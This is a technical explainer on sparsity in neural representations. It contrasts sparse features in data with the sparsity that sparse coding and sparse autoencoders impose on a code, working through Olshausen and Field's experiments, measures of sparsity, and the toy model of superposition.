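# Sparse features in the data and sparsity imposed on a network's code

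## Features, codes and what it means for either to be sparse

A list of numbers is sparse when most of its entries are zero, or close enough to zero to ignore. Sparsity entered the study of neural representation through neuroscience. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained a model to describe natural images with a penalty that kept most of its units inactive. The units came to resemble cells in the visual cortex. Superposition theory, a later account of artificial neural networks, starts from sparsity in the data instead. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on synthetic data whose properties occurred rarely, and found that the networks represented more of those properties in a layer than the layer had dimensions, without any penalty on activity.

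Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent, now combine the two ideas by fitting a sparse code to those numbers in networks that weren't trained to be sparse. It is hard to tell whether the structure they find comes from the data, the training or the fitting method, partly because "sparse" can describe several different objects.

### Activations, features and directions

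For each input, every layer of a neural network produces a list *h* of *m* numbers, called its activations, one for each unit. A layer of 100 units gives 100 numbers for every image, or for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. We can also picture *h* as a point in a space with *m* dimensions, where each unit is an axis.

Elhage and colleagues use "neuron" only for units whose axes the architecture makes special, for instance by applying an activation function to each number separately. The most common such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, don't pass through such a function. One could rotate their axes and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights without changing the network's output, so there is no reason to expect any single axis to mean something.

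A feature is a property of the input, such as "this patch contains a horizontal edge" or "this sentence mentions a dog". Each feature acts as a variable xᵢ that equals zero when the property is absent. Which properties count as features is unsettled. Elhage and colleagues leaned towards properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they conceded that this definition is slightly circular. They also considered counting any function of the input, which would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", and counting only concepts that people understand, which would exclude whatever a network learns to represent before people understand it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) instead places features inside the network, as the units of its representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors. Defining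 features as properties of the input is more useful for questions of sparsity, because one can ask how often a property occurs. A fitting method returns dictionary elements, which may or may not correspond to features.

The linear picture connects features to activations. Each feature *i* has a direction Wᵢ, a list of *m* numbers, and the activations are the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its value:

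h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ = Wx

Here *x* is the list of all *n* feature values and *W* is the matrix whose columns are the directions. For example, a layer of two units might have direction (1, 1) for "the text is in French" and (1, −1) for "the text mentions a dog". A French text that doesn't mention a dog then gives h = (1, 1), and one that does gives (2, 0). Only the step from feature values to activations is linear; detecting French may take a long and very nonlinear computation in earlier layers. This linear description is a hypothesis about real networks, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) states it as an approximation. *W* and *x* are known in a toy model, but only *h* can be observed directly in a trained language model.

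Both units in that example mix the two features, but each feature can still be recovered exactly because their directions are at right angles. Multiplying *h* entry by entry with (1, 1), adding the products and halving the sum gives the value of "French". Shi and colleagues use a rotated code of this kind to distinguish mixed units from superposition. Units can be mixed merely because of how the axes are chosen, whereas superposition requires feature directions that overlap, as they must once a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Reading one feature then picks up a little of the others, an error called interference, which the rarity of features can make tolerable.

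### Dictionaries and overcompleteness

A dictionary is a set of directions, called elements, that can be added together in varying amounts to rebuild an input. The list of amounts for one input is its code. Dictionary learning is the task of finding good elements from examples alone. A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more elements than the data have dimensions, a case that *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) examines at length. With an overcomplete dictionary, the code for an input is no longer unique. For example, if the elements are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the point (1, 1) can be rebuilt from the first two elements, from the third alone, or from half of each of the three. All three codes are exact, but a preference for few active elements selects the third element alone. Overcomplete dictionaries are usually combined with sparsity because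 it gives a way to choose among such codes.

How sparse a code is depends on the code as well as on the things it represents. Elhage and colleagues borrow an example with sixteen items, four shapes in four colours. A local code gives each item its own neuron, so one neuron in sixteen is active. A code with four shape neurons and four colour neurons has two active out of eight. Four on-or-off neurons are also enough, since they have 2⁴ = 16 patterns, and on average across the sixteen items, two of the four neurons are active.

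### Four things that can be sparse

Feature sparsity is the claim that each feature is absent from most inputs in the data, so the probability *p* that a feature is active is small. (Elhage and colleagues write *S* for the probability of absence, so S = 1 − p.) They base this claim on the ordinary observation that most positions in an image contain no curve or dog's head, and most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King. But the claim holds only relative to a chosen set of features. "Does not refer to Martin Luther King" is also a property of tokens, and nearly every token has it, so a feature set built from such negations would be dense. Measuring feature sparsity in a real corpus therefore requires first deciding which properties count as features.

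Code sparsity, for a network's units, means that only a few of them are active on any one input. Anyone with access to the network can check this by recording the activations *h* over many inputs and counting how many units are active on each.

Weight sparsity means that most connections between units have strength zero. It doesn't depend on the input, because the weights stay fixed while the inputs change, and it neither implies sparse units nor follows from them. A layer in which each unit copies one incoming number has almost all its weights at zero, but its units are as dense as the numbers they copy. A layer with no zero weights can have sparse units if each unit subtracts a large constant before its ReLU. *Inhibition benefits neural system identification*, a 2026 paper on network models of neurons, accordingly scores a layer's weights and activations separately.

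The remaining candidate is the code of a second model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the activations of a trained network and reconstructs them from a long vector, *z*, that its training forces to be mostly zero. Because the SAE's training imposes this sparsity, it isn't evidence about the first network or its data. Evidence can come only from comparing how many active elements the SAE needs to reconstruct those activations accurately with how many it needs for activations that have no sparse structure.

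### Measuring sparsity

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) compares fifteen measures, starting from the intuition that a sparse list holds a large share of its energy in a small number of entries. The simplest measure is L0, the number of nonzero entries. For a network or an SAE, it is the number of units active on an input. L0 counts an entry of 0.0001 the same as an entry of 1,000, so a trace of noise makes any list fully dense. The usual fix is to count only entries that pass a threshold, but the result then depends on the threshold chosen. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* (Zylberberg and DeWeese, 2013), for example, uses a threshold of four spikes to count active units in neural recordings. L0 also provides no useful gradient for training, because a small change to a nonzero entry doesn't change the count.

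The L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, changes smoothly with the size of each entry, which makes it a convenient penalty, but it is a poor measure of sparsity. Hurley and Rickard's test lists [0, 1, 3, 5] and [0, 2, 3, 4] both sum to 9, though the energy of the first is more concentrated. Doubling the first list gives [0, 2, 6, 10], which is just as sparse but sums to 18. L1 therefore falls when a code shrinks without becoming sparser, so anyone who uses it as a penalty must also stop the dictionary elements from growing to compensate.

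Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. In the form used in *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations*, a study of responses in a visual area of the brain, it is

kurtosis = mean of (r − r̄)⁴ ÷ [mean of (r − r̄)²]² − 3

where *r* runs over the responses and r̄ is their mean. The 3 makes the score of a Gaussian bell curve zero. A unit that sits near its mean almost always and jumps far from it now and then scores high. The scale is very uneven, however. For a unit that is either 0 or 1, the formula gives −2 when the unit is on half the time, about 5 when it is on a tenth of the time, and 195 when it is on for one input in 200. Hurley and Rickard saw the same behaviour in simulation and warned that kurtosis gives little indication of growing sparsity until a list is already quite sparse. The only one of their fifteen measures to pass all six of their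 tests was the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth.

Any of these scores can run in two directions. Picture a grid with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Population sparseness looks along a row, at many units on one input; lifetime sparseness looks down a column, at one unit over many inputs. One formula, due to Vinje and Gallant, serves for both, as in *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*:

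S = [1 − (mean of r)² ÷ (mean of r²)] ÷ (1 − 1/n)

*S* is 0 when all *n* responses are equal and approaches 1 when only a few are large. This *S* is a score for responses and is unrelated to the probability of absence above. When responses are either on or off and *n* is large, *S* is roughly the share of responses that are off.

A grid can have sparse rows but some dense columns, or sparse columns but some dense rows. Suppose the grid has 100 inputs as rows and 100 units as columns, with 500 of its 10,000 cells active. If the same five units are active on every input and the other 95 never are, every row is sparse but five columns are completely dense. If instead all 100 units are active on the same five inputs and inactive on the rest, every column is sparse but five rows are completely dense. The average share of active cells is 5% in both cases, so the average alone does not distinguish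 them.

### A thousand rare features in a hundred units

Suppose the data have 1,000 features, each present with probability 0.005 independently of the others and equal to 1 when present. A layer of 100 units receives them through h = Wx, and all 100,000 weights are nonzero. On average, 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 features are present in each input.

Leaving aside exact cancellations, a unit is zero only when no feature is active. The probability of that is 0.995^1000, or about 0.0067, so the unit is nonzero on about 99.3% of inputs. All 100 units depend on the same features, so they are nonzero on the same inputs. A typical input therefore has sparse features, with five of the 1,000 entries in *x* nonzero, and a dense code, with all 100 entries in *h* nonzero.

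Choosing a threshold would not make the code sparse, as its kurtosis shows. Each feature has a kurtosis of 195. A unit that sums 1,000 such features with weights of roughly equal size has a kurtosis of about 195 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2, which is hard to distinguish from a Gaussian's. Elhage and colleagues attribute this to the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent variables tends towards a Gaussian even when the variables themselves are far from Gaussian. A researcher who recorded these units one at a time would see no sign of the sparse features behind them.

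If each unit passes its sum through a ReLU, and positive and negative weights are equally common, negative sums become zero and a unit is active on about half the inputs. If the weights are sparse, so that each feature feeds a single unit and each unit collects ten features, a unit is active on only 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%, of inputs. That code is sparse even though each unit responds to ten features, but it is worse than the dense code in one respect, because the feature responsible for a unit's activity can't be identified from the layer's activations.

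### Which side of the model the neurons are on

| | Sparse by assumption | Dense | Sparse by force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | The make-up of each input: a few elements are enough to describe it | The input, such as the pixels of an image | The model's own code |
| Superposition theory | The features of the data | The activations *h*, in the basic case | Nothing |
| Sparse autoencoder | The features behind the activations | The activations *h* of the network under study | The code *z* of the second model |

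Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders solve nearly the same mathematical problem, but neurons are usually the code in the first and the data in the second, a reversal that Elhage and colleagues remark on in a note. Neuroscientists usually think of biological neurons as a sparse code for their inputs. In vision, the pixels are the dense data, and the dictionary elements are the image patterns that the neurons represent. One physical reason to expect a sparse code is that neural activity uses energy. If energy use rises in proportion to firing rate, or more slowly, a brain saves energy by concentrating its activity in few neurons.

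In interpretability, the dense data are neuron activations. Researchers record a layer's activations on *d* inputs and stack them into a *d* × *m* table *H*. They then look for a *d* × *n* table *A*, mostly zeros, and an *n* × *m* dictionary *B* such that *AB* is close to *H*. Each row of *B* is a direction in the space of neurons, and each row of *A* lists how much of each direction one input contains. For the layer of 100 units above, *H* would have almost no zeros, while the hoped-for *A* would have 1,000 columns and about five nonzero entries per row.

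The reversal also changes how the results can be checked. Olshausen and Field could compare their learned units with cells that physiologists had already recorded. The table *A* can't be checked this way, because no part of the network stores it. It exists only as the output of the fit, and the researcher chooses even its width *n*.

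## Sparse coding: a penalty that makes a code sparse

Each neuron in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, responds to light in only a small part of the visual field. Its receptive field is the pattern of light and dark in that part that makes it respond. Physiologists had found that the receptive fields of simple cells, a common type of neuron in this area, are localised (limited to a small region), oriented (elongated in one direction, like an edge) and bandpass (tuned to detail of a particular fineness). By the mid-1990s several groups had trained learning algorithms on photographs of natural scenes, hoping to obtain units with such receptive fields. None had produced a set that had all three properties and could also represent any image patch. Olshausen and Field proposed that searching for a sparse code would be enough to produce such a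 set.

### An image as a weighted sum of patterns

Their model describes a small patch of an image as a sum of patterns, each the size of the patch:

I(x, y) = a₁φ₁(x, y) + a₂φ₂(x, y) + … + aₙφₙ(x, y)

Here I(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel at position (x, y). The patterns φᵢ, which Olshausen and Field call basis functions, are dictionary elements, and the coefficients aᵢ are the code. Every image shares the same basis functions but has its own coefficients.

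Infinitely many sets of basis functions can rebuild every patch exactly. A set with one basis function per pixel does so, for instance, though it reveals nothing about images. Olshausen and Field chose among the sets by minimising a cost with two parts:

E = Σ over pixels [I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The squared error measures how badly the code rebuilds the patch, and the penalty grows as activity spreads over more coefficients. The constant λ sets how much error to accept for a sparser code, and σ sets the scale on which a coefficient counts as large. Setting *S* to |x|, log(1 + x²) or −e^(−x²) gave similar results.

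All three functions favour sparse codes. For example, each gives the code (1, 0) a lower penalty than the code (0.71, 0.71), even though the two have the same energy, since the squares of the coefficients add up to 1 in both. With |x| the penalty is 1 for the sparse code and 1.41 for the spread one. With log(1 + x²) it is 0.69 against 0.81, and with −e^(−x²) it is −1.37 against −1.21. A penalty on the squares themselves would be the same for both codes.

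### What the penalty does to one coefficient

Suppose there is a single basis function and the coefficient that would rebuild the input exactly is 2. With λ = 1 and the L1 penalty |a|, the cost is

(2 − a)² + |a|

For positive *a*, the slope of this cost is −2(2 − a) + 1, which is zero at a = 1.5. The cost there is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, compared with 2 at a = 2. The best code is therefore a quarter smaller than the input, because removing the remaining error would add 0.5 to the penalty and take only 0.25 off the squared error.

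If the error-free value is 0.4 instead, the best coefficient is exactly zero. Raising *a* from 0 to 0.1 lowers the squared error by 0.07, from 0.16 to 0.09, but adds 0.1 to the penalty. For any positive error-free value *b*, the best coefficient is b − λ/2 when *b* exceeds λ/2 and zero otherwise. Negative values work the same way with the sign reversed. An L1 penalty thus sets small coefficients to zero and shrinks the others toward zero by the same amount, an effect called shrinkage.

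Unlike L1, the logarithmic penalty with λ = 1 halves small values without making them zero, and it hardly changes large ones. It turns 0.4 into about 0.20, 2 into about 1.54, and 10 into 9.9, where L1 would turn 10 into 9.5. Olshausen and Field used the logarithmic penalty in their main experiment, so their code was sparse in the sense that most coefficients were near zero and a few were large.

### Finding the code, then the basis functions

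The algorithm has two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop takes a single image, holds the basis functions fixed and adjusts the coefficients until the cost stops falling. Each coefficient changes at the rate

bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

bᵢ is the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of basis function *i* and the image, and it measures how well they match. Cᵢⱼ measures the match between basis functions *i* and *j* in the same way, so the middle term subtracts what the active basis functions already account for. The last term, in which S′ is the slope of *S*, pushes the coefficient towards zero.

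The middle term matters when basis functions overlap. Suppose φ₁ and φ₂ both have length 1, their match is 0.8, and the image is exactly φ₁. Then b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.8, so a system that only reported these matches would show two active units. In the inner loop, once a₁ is near 1, the drive to the second unit is about 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0, and the penalty keeps a₂ at zero, leaving only the first unit active.

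A unit's response therefore depends on which other units are active, and the code is a nonlinear function of the image even though the reconstruction is a linear function of the code. In their 1997 paper on overcomplete codes, Olshausen and Field suggested that this could explain the weak nonlinearities that physiologists had measured in simple cells.

The outer loop changes the basis functions. After the inner loop has settled on a code, some error remains, because the penalty has removed or reduced coefficients. Each basis function then moves a small step in the direction of

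(leftover error) × aᵢ

averaged over many images. A basis function with a coefficient of zero on an image doesn't learn from that image, and one with a large coefficient moves towards the part of the image that the code missed. Over many images, the procedure finds basis functions whose codes lose as little as possible when the penalty removes their small coefficients.

As with the L1 penalties discussed earlier, the algorithm must also stop the basis functions from growing. Olshausen and Field continually adjusted the length of each basis function so that all the coefficients kept the same variance. Olshausen soon described this fix as rather ad hoc.

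### The penalty as a claim about the data

The penalty also has a reading in terms of probability, which George Harpur pointed out to Olshausen and Field. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, worked it out. Imagine that each image arises in three steps. Some process draws every coefficient independently from a distribution proportional to e^(−βS(a)), adds up the basis functions in those amounts, and then adds Gaussian noise with variance σ_N² to each pixel. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps and taking the negative logarithm gives

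(squared error) / 2σ_N² + β Σᵢ S(aᵢ) + constant

Multiplying through by 2σ_N² turns this into the cost *E*, with λ = 2σ_N²β. The code that minimises *E* is therefore the most probable code for the image, if images do arise this way. The prior is the distribution of the coefficients before anyone has seen the image, and the penalty is its negative logarithm.

Each choice of *S* thus corresponds to a belief about how coefficients are distributed. Olshausen and Field (1996) explained in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* that |x| corresponds to an exponential distribution and log(1 + x²) to a Cauchy distribution, which has a peak at zero and very heavy tails. In the one-coefficient example, λ = 1 would follow from a noise variance of 0.5 and β = 1. The coefficient that best fits the image alone is 2, but the prior makes values near zero more likely, so the most probable value is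 1.5. The formula for λ also explains why a noisier image should have a sparser code, since small coefficients are less credible when there is more noise.

On this reading, sparse coding assumes that the data has feature sparsity, which may not be true. *Sparse Coding with Multi-layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* (2021) describes sparse coding as an inductive bias, a built-in assumption that only a few factors matter for any one data point. Sparse coding also assumes that the features are independent, because the cost adds a separate penalty for each coefficient, and adding log probabilities corresponds to multiplying the probabilities. Olshausen expected independence to fail for natural images and suggested priors that allow dependence between coefficients.

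Learning the basis functions then means making the distribution of images that the model would generate as close as possible to the real one. Ideally, the algorithm would consider every code that could have produced an image, weighted by its probability, but that sum is too large to compute. Olshausen and Field in effect used only the most probable code, which is reasonable if the noise is small. This shortcut causes a problem when one also tries to learn the prior. Olshausen proposed fitting a separate β for each coefficient, but warned that the shortcut might push the fit towards flat priors, because a flat prior imposes no penalty and so allows perfect reconstruction. An algorithm that uses the shortcut is therefore a poor way to measure how sparse the data are. Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, also treated an overcomplete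 basis as a probabilistic model of the data.

A method can make the same assumption without an explicit penalty. Independent component analysis looks for a linear code whose units are statistically independent. *The “Independent Components” of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1997) applied it to natural scenes and obtained edge filters. An earlier version of the algorithm maximised the information that a network's outputs carry about its inputs. Olshausen showed that this version solves the same problem as sparse coding when there is no noise and there are exactly as many basis functions as input dimensions. The slope of the curve that the network applies to each output acts as the prior distribution. When two methods share a prior in this way, similar results from both are weaker independent confirmation than they seem.

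### The experiment on natural scenes

Olshausen and Field used ten 512 × 512-pixel photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Coarse variations in brightness account for most of the variance in natural scenes, so the squared error on unfiltered images would mostly reflect them. To compensate, the researchers first filtered the images to boost finer detail. The filter also cut the very finest detail, where the square grid of pixels creates artefacts.

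They then trained 192 basis functions on patches of 16 × 16 pixels, starting from random values. They updated the basis functions after every 100 patches, and the functions stopped changing after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patch presentations. The ratio λ/σ was 0.14, with σ² equal to the variance of the images. Each patch had 256 pixels, so the code wasn't overcomplete relative to the pixel count, though the filter had also reduced the number of dimensions along which the patches could vary.

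The learned functions were oriented and covered several spatial scales, and nearly all were localised, except those for the coarsest detail. To compare them with physiological measurements, Olshausen and Field presented single bright spots at every position and recorded each coefficient's response, as one might to map a cell. The mapped fields closely resembled the basis functions. On average they covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency, where an octave is a doubling, and were 1.3 times as long as wide. They were somewhat narrower in frequency and rounder than the fields of simple cells, which cover about 1.5 octaves and are about twice as long as wide, though Olshausen and Field judged the two reasonably similar.

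They also compared the coefficients before and after training, keeping λ/σ the same. Entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a coefficient at a fixed precision, fell from 4.6 to 4.0. Kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails, rose from 7.0 to 20. The trained model's mean squared error was 10% of the images' variance.

Before training, when the basis functions were still random, the coefficients already had a kurtosis of 7.0, whereas a Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of zero. Olshausen and Field attributed this to the sparsifying step, in which the inner loop pushes small coefficients towards zero, as it would for any basis. Part of the high kurtosis in a trained code therefore comes from this step rather than from training, and the trained value has to be compared with the value for a random basis before it can count as evidence about images.

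### What the images contribute

Olshausen and Field conjectured that natural images have "sparse structure", meaning that a few descriptors from a large set are enough to describe any given image. They found their result unsurprising because they thought it simply reflected the localised, oriented structure of natural images. Three of their own comparisons are relevant to whether that is right.

Principal component analysis finds directions at right angles to each other that capture as much of the variance as possible. Unlike sparse coding, it depends only on how pairs of pixels vary together. When applied to patches of natural scenes, it gives patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly look nothing like receptive fields. Olshausen and Field got components that looked the same from images with the amplitude spectrum of natural scenes but random phases. Any image is a sum of waves,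 and the amplitude spectrum records how strong each wave is while the phases record where its peaks fall. At a sharp edge, the peaks of many waves line up. Randomising the phases destroys this alignment and, as *Two-Dimensional Hermite Filters Simplify the Description of High-Order Statistics of Natural Images* notes, effectively leaves Gaussian noise with the original spectrum. Principal component analysis therefore can't distinguish a photograph from this noise.

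In their companion paper, Olshausen and Field make the same point without any learning. They took an image of squiggly lines, measured the joint statistics of every pair of pixels within a radius of 8 pixels, and generated a new image with matching statistics. The lines did not reappear. When they instead matched the joint statistics of 3 × 3 blocks of pixels, lines appeared. An oriented line is a relation between at least three points, so a method restricted to pairs can't find it.

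For the third comparison, they applied sparse coding to artificial images whose parts they knew. In the first set, each pixel took its value independently from an exponential distribution peaked at zero. The second set used the same kind of sparse values for gratings (striped patterns) instead of pixels, and the third combined sparse amounts of overlapping localised stripes. Starting from random basis functions each time, the algorithm recovered single pixels, gratings and localised stripes respectively. This is good evidence that the penalty doesn't create edges by itself, because the same penalty gave different elements for different data.

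However, all three artificial sets were sparse by construction, and the comparison with random phases involved only principal component analysis. The 1996 experiments did not test sparse coding on data without sparse structure.

Work that used no penalty also provides evidence of sparsity in natural images. Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, measured the responses of fixed filters to 55 calibrated natural scenes and found that kurtosis peaked when the filters' bandwidths matched those of cells in the mammalian visual cortex. He proposed that the structure that makes sparse coding possible lies in the phases, which agrees with the phase-randomised comparison. Because his filters were fixed, the sparsity he measured can't come from an inner loop that removes small coefficients.

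The measured sparseness of natural images can still depend heavily on the filters. *Uncomfortable images produce non-sparse responses in a model of primary visual cortex*, a later model study, tested two versions of Field's model on the same natural images. The kurtosis across the population of units was 6.2 with Field's original settings and 149 with settings based on physiological data. Any single number for how sparse natural images are therefore depends on what is measured in them.

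Variation in contrast can also produce high kurtosis, even without edges or other rare parts. Natural images have calm regions such as sky and busy regions such as foliage, so the size of a filter's responses varies from place to place. Suppose the responses within each region are exactly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 5 in one region in ten and 1 in the rest. The average of the squared standard deviation is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4, the average of its fourth power is 63.4, and the kurtosis of all the responses together is 3 × 63.4 ÷ 3.4² − 3, or about 13. Sinz and Bethge (2008) found that contrast gain control, which adjusts a unit's response for the local contrast, can do much to remove redundancy from natural images, which is consistent with a real role for contrast.

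Of the three properties that Olshausen and Field set out to explain, orientation has the weakest support from image statistics alone. In *Natural Image Coding in V1*, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) measured how much orientation matters when filters are optimised for natural images. They found a large range of filters without any orientation that did nearly as well as the best oriented ones. They concluded that the standard model, a bank of linear filters, can't establish a strong link between orientation selectivity and the statistics of natural images. The 1996 result still stands, since an optimisation can reliably reach oriented functions even when their advantage is small. But the inference that the cortex has oriented cells because natural images are sparse is weaker than pictures of the learned functions suggest.

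### The penalty on data without sparse structure

What sparse coding does with unstructured data can be worked out in a simple case. Let the inputs be Gaussian noise with the same variance in every direction, and let the basis functions be at right angles to each other, have length 1 and be as many as the input dimensions. The error-free coefficients are then independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. With an L1 penalty, the inner loop sets each one to zero if its size is below λ/2 and otherwise moves it towards zero by λ/2. The results for three values of λ follow from the formula for the Gaussian curve:

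| λ | Coefficients at exactly zero | Kurtosis of the coefficients | Variance lost in reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27% | 1.5 | 10% |
| 2 | 68% | 8.9 | 52% |
| 4 | 95% | 93 | 92% |

Raising λ can make the code for pure noise as sparse as desired, but it also increases the reconstruction error. At λ = 2 the kurtosis is already above the 7.0 that Olshausen and Field reported for their random basis, though the two numbers are only loosely comparable because their penalty and basis functions differed from the ones here. At the 10% error that their trained model reached, the code for noise has a kurtosis of 1.5, compared with their 20.

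Suppose instead that the data do consist of rare parts, with each coefficient zero 95% of the time and otherwise plus or minus 4.47, which again gives a variance of 1. If the basis functions match the parts, λ = 0.7 leaves 95% of the coefficients at zero and loses only 0.6% of the variance, because each active coefficient shrinks by just 0.35. Reaching the same share of zeros on Gaussian noise loses 92% of the variance. The number of active coefficients is therefore informative only together with the error, and a comparison between two kinds of data is fair only if one of these quantities is the same for both.

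The outer loop also behaves differently in the two cases. Suppose the data have two parts at right angles, of which only one is usually present, with value *v*. If the basis functions point along the parts, the L1 penalty for rebuilding such an input is λ*v*. If both are turned by 45 degrees, the same input needs two coefficients of 0.71*v*, and the penalty is about 41% higher. The objective therefore falls as the basis functions turn towards the parts, and learning ends there. For the Gaussian noise, rotating the basis functions together doesn't change the objective, so their final orientation depends on where they started.

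Sparse coding run on unstructured data should therefore give a sparse code whose dictionary changes from one random start to the next. The 1996 algorithm recovered known parts from random starting values, which is better evidence of sparse structure than the sparsity of the resulting code. But agreement between starts is also limited evidence, because natural images contain regularities other than rare parts, such as the variation in contrast described above, and these can also give some directions a lower penalty than others.

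### How sparse a trained code ends up

A code's final sparsity depends on the settings as well as the data, and even the direction in which sparsity changes during learning can be misleading. Berkes and colleagues recorded activity in the primary visual cortex of young ferrets watching natural films and found that it became less sparse as the animals matured. They took this as evidence against sparse coding because they assumed that a model must become sparser as it learns a sparse code.

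Zylberberg and DeWeese tested the assumption in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*. They ran the published Olshausen–Field program, changing only the initial size of the random basis functions. Sparseness rose during learning when the basis functions started large and fell when they started small. In both cases the average length of the basis functions ended up around 0.5.

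This happens because small basis functions need large coefficients to rebuild an image. Large coefficients incur a large penalty, so the inner loop turns off units that add only a little. Large basis functions need only small coefficients, which incur a smaller penalty, so activity can spread over more units. Since the algorithm adjusts the basis functions' lengths slowly, the code gradually moves from its initial sparseness to a level set by the model's parameters, and it can become more or less sparse as a result.

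They found the same with SAILnet, their own model of spiking neurons, in which each neuron adjusts its threshold to keep a fixed average firing rate. SAILnet became less sparse as it learned when it started with high thresholds and strong inhibition between neurons, and sparser when it started with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition. Both versions learned receptive fields that matched a set of 250 from macaque monkeys, with no significant difference in the quality of the match.

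Their result removes one argument against sparse coding in the ferret's cortex, but it doesn't show that the cortex performs sparse coding. It also affects how to read the 1996 experiment, in which kurtosis rose from 7.0 to 20. The size of that rise doesn't measure how much structure the algorithm found, because how sparse a random basis looks depends on the length of its basis functions. A random basis is a useful comparison only if it matches the trained model in something that matters, such as reconstruction error.

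Dodds and DeWeese (2019), in *On the Sparse Structure of Natural Sounds and Natural Images*, made such a comparison and applied one algorithm to both photographs and recorded speech. They cut the photographs into patches of 80 × 80 pixels and the speech into segments of 216 milliseconds, which they converted to spectrograms (charts of the energy at each frequency over time). They reduced both to 200 dimensions with equal variance. They measured a unit's sparseness by how far the ratio of its average absolute activity to its root-mean-square activity falls below the Gaussian value of about 0.80. Gaussian activity therefore scores zero, and the sharper-peaked Laplace distribution scores about 0.09.

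With 200 dictionary elements, as many as the data had dimensions, Dodds and DeWeese could test whether the sparsity came from the data. They projected the data directly onto each element, with no penalty and no inner loop, and scored the sparseness of each projection. Random directions had a median score of 0.025 for images and 0.008 for speech, and nearly all the learned elements scored higher than every random direction. The projections also correlated with the sparse coding coefficients at 0.97, and the sparseness scores of the two agreed at better than 0.99. In this setting, the learned elements point along directions in which the data are sparse, and the inner loop adds very little.

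Sparse coding had no part in choosing these random directions, and they show that whitened image patches are close to Gaussian in most directions. But a random direction covers the whole patch, so it averages over regions of low and high contrast, which reduces the effect of that variation. A localised filter doesn't average over the whole patch. Some of the gap between learned and random directions could therefore come from the learned ones being localised, whatever their shape within the region they cover.

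With 2,000 elements, ten for each dimension, the learned dictionary still had sparser activity than the random one when Dodds and DeWeese set λ separately for each so that both reached the same reconstruction error. But the sparseness of an element's activity no longer followed from the sparseness of the data in its direction. The correlation between the two was −0.12 for speech and −0.30 for images. With so many overlapping elements, whether one is active depends mostly on which other elements could describe the same input. How rarely an element is active is therefore a poor guide to how rare the corresponding property is. This matters for the dictionaries that interpretability researchers fit to network activations, because those are usually overcomplete too.

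The shape of a unit's activity was more closely tied to the data than its sparseness was. Speech units were much more lopsided than image units, and lopsidedness in the 2,000-element codes followed from the data, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.66 for the two kinds of data. Among the most distinctive speech elements in the smaller dictionary were harmonic stacks, patterns of energy at whole-number multiples of one frequency. A harmonic stack is either absent or present at any of a wide range of volumes, and it almost never occurs in reverse, as a broad sound with energy missing at regular intervals. This is close to a feature in the sense used here. The algorithm allowed negative coefficients, so it would not be expected to produce such lopsided activity unless the data contained it.

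Dodds and DeWeese also trained SAILnet on the same data to test whether the learned elements depend on the method. On images, SAILnet found a good match to every type of element that ordinary sparse coding had found. On speech, it missed several types, including checkerboard-patterned elements, along which the data are only moderately sparse. When they prepared the images differently, the typical sparseness scores changed substantially, although the learned elements remained similar.

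## Superposition: how rare features come to share dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built a small toy network with fewer dimensions than there were features and trained it only to reproduce its input, without the penalty on activity used in sparse coding. Because they had chosen the features themselves, they could check how the network represented each one.

### The toy model

Each input is a list *x* of *n* feature values. Each feature is active with probability *p*, and its value is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In most of the experiments all features have the same *p* and are active independently of one another. The network squeezes the *n* values into *m* activations, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild them:

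h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The first line is the linear picture introduced earlier, and the second reads the features back. To read feature *i*, the network multiplies *h* entry by entry with the feature's direction Wᵢ, sums the products, adds a constant bᵢ called the bias, and applies the ReLU. The network uses the same matrix *W* to write and read features, so each feature has only one direction.

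Training minimises a weighted squared error:

L = Σ over inputs Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature *i* counts, to reflect that some features help a real network more than others. In a classifier that tells dog breeds apart, for example, a detector for floppy ears would be very important. No term in the loss rewards sparse activity, so *h* can be as dense as the layer of 100 units in the earlier example.

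In a trained network, the length of Wᵢ is near 1 if the network represents feature *i* fully and near 0 if it does not represent it. The overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ, the dot product of the two features' directions, measures how much feature *j* changes the reading of feature *i*.

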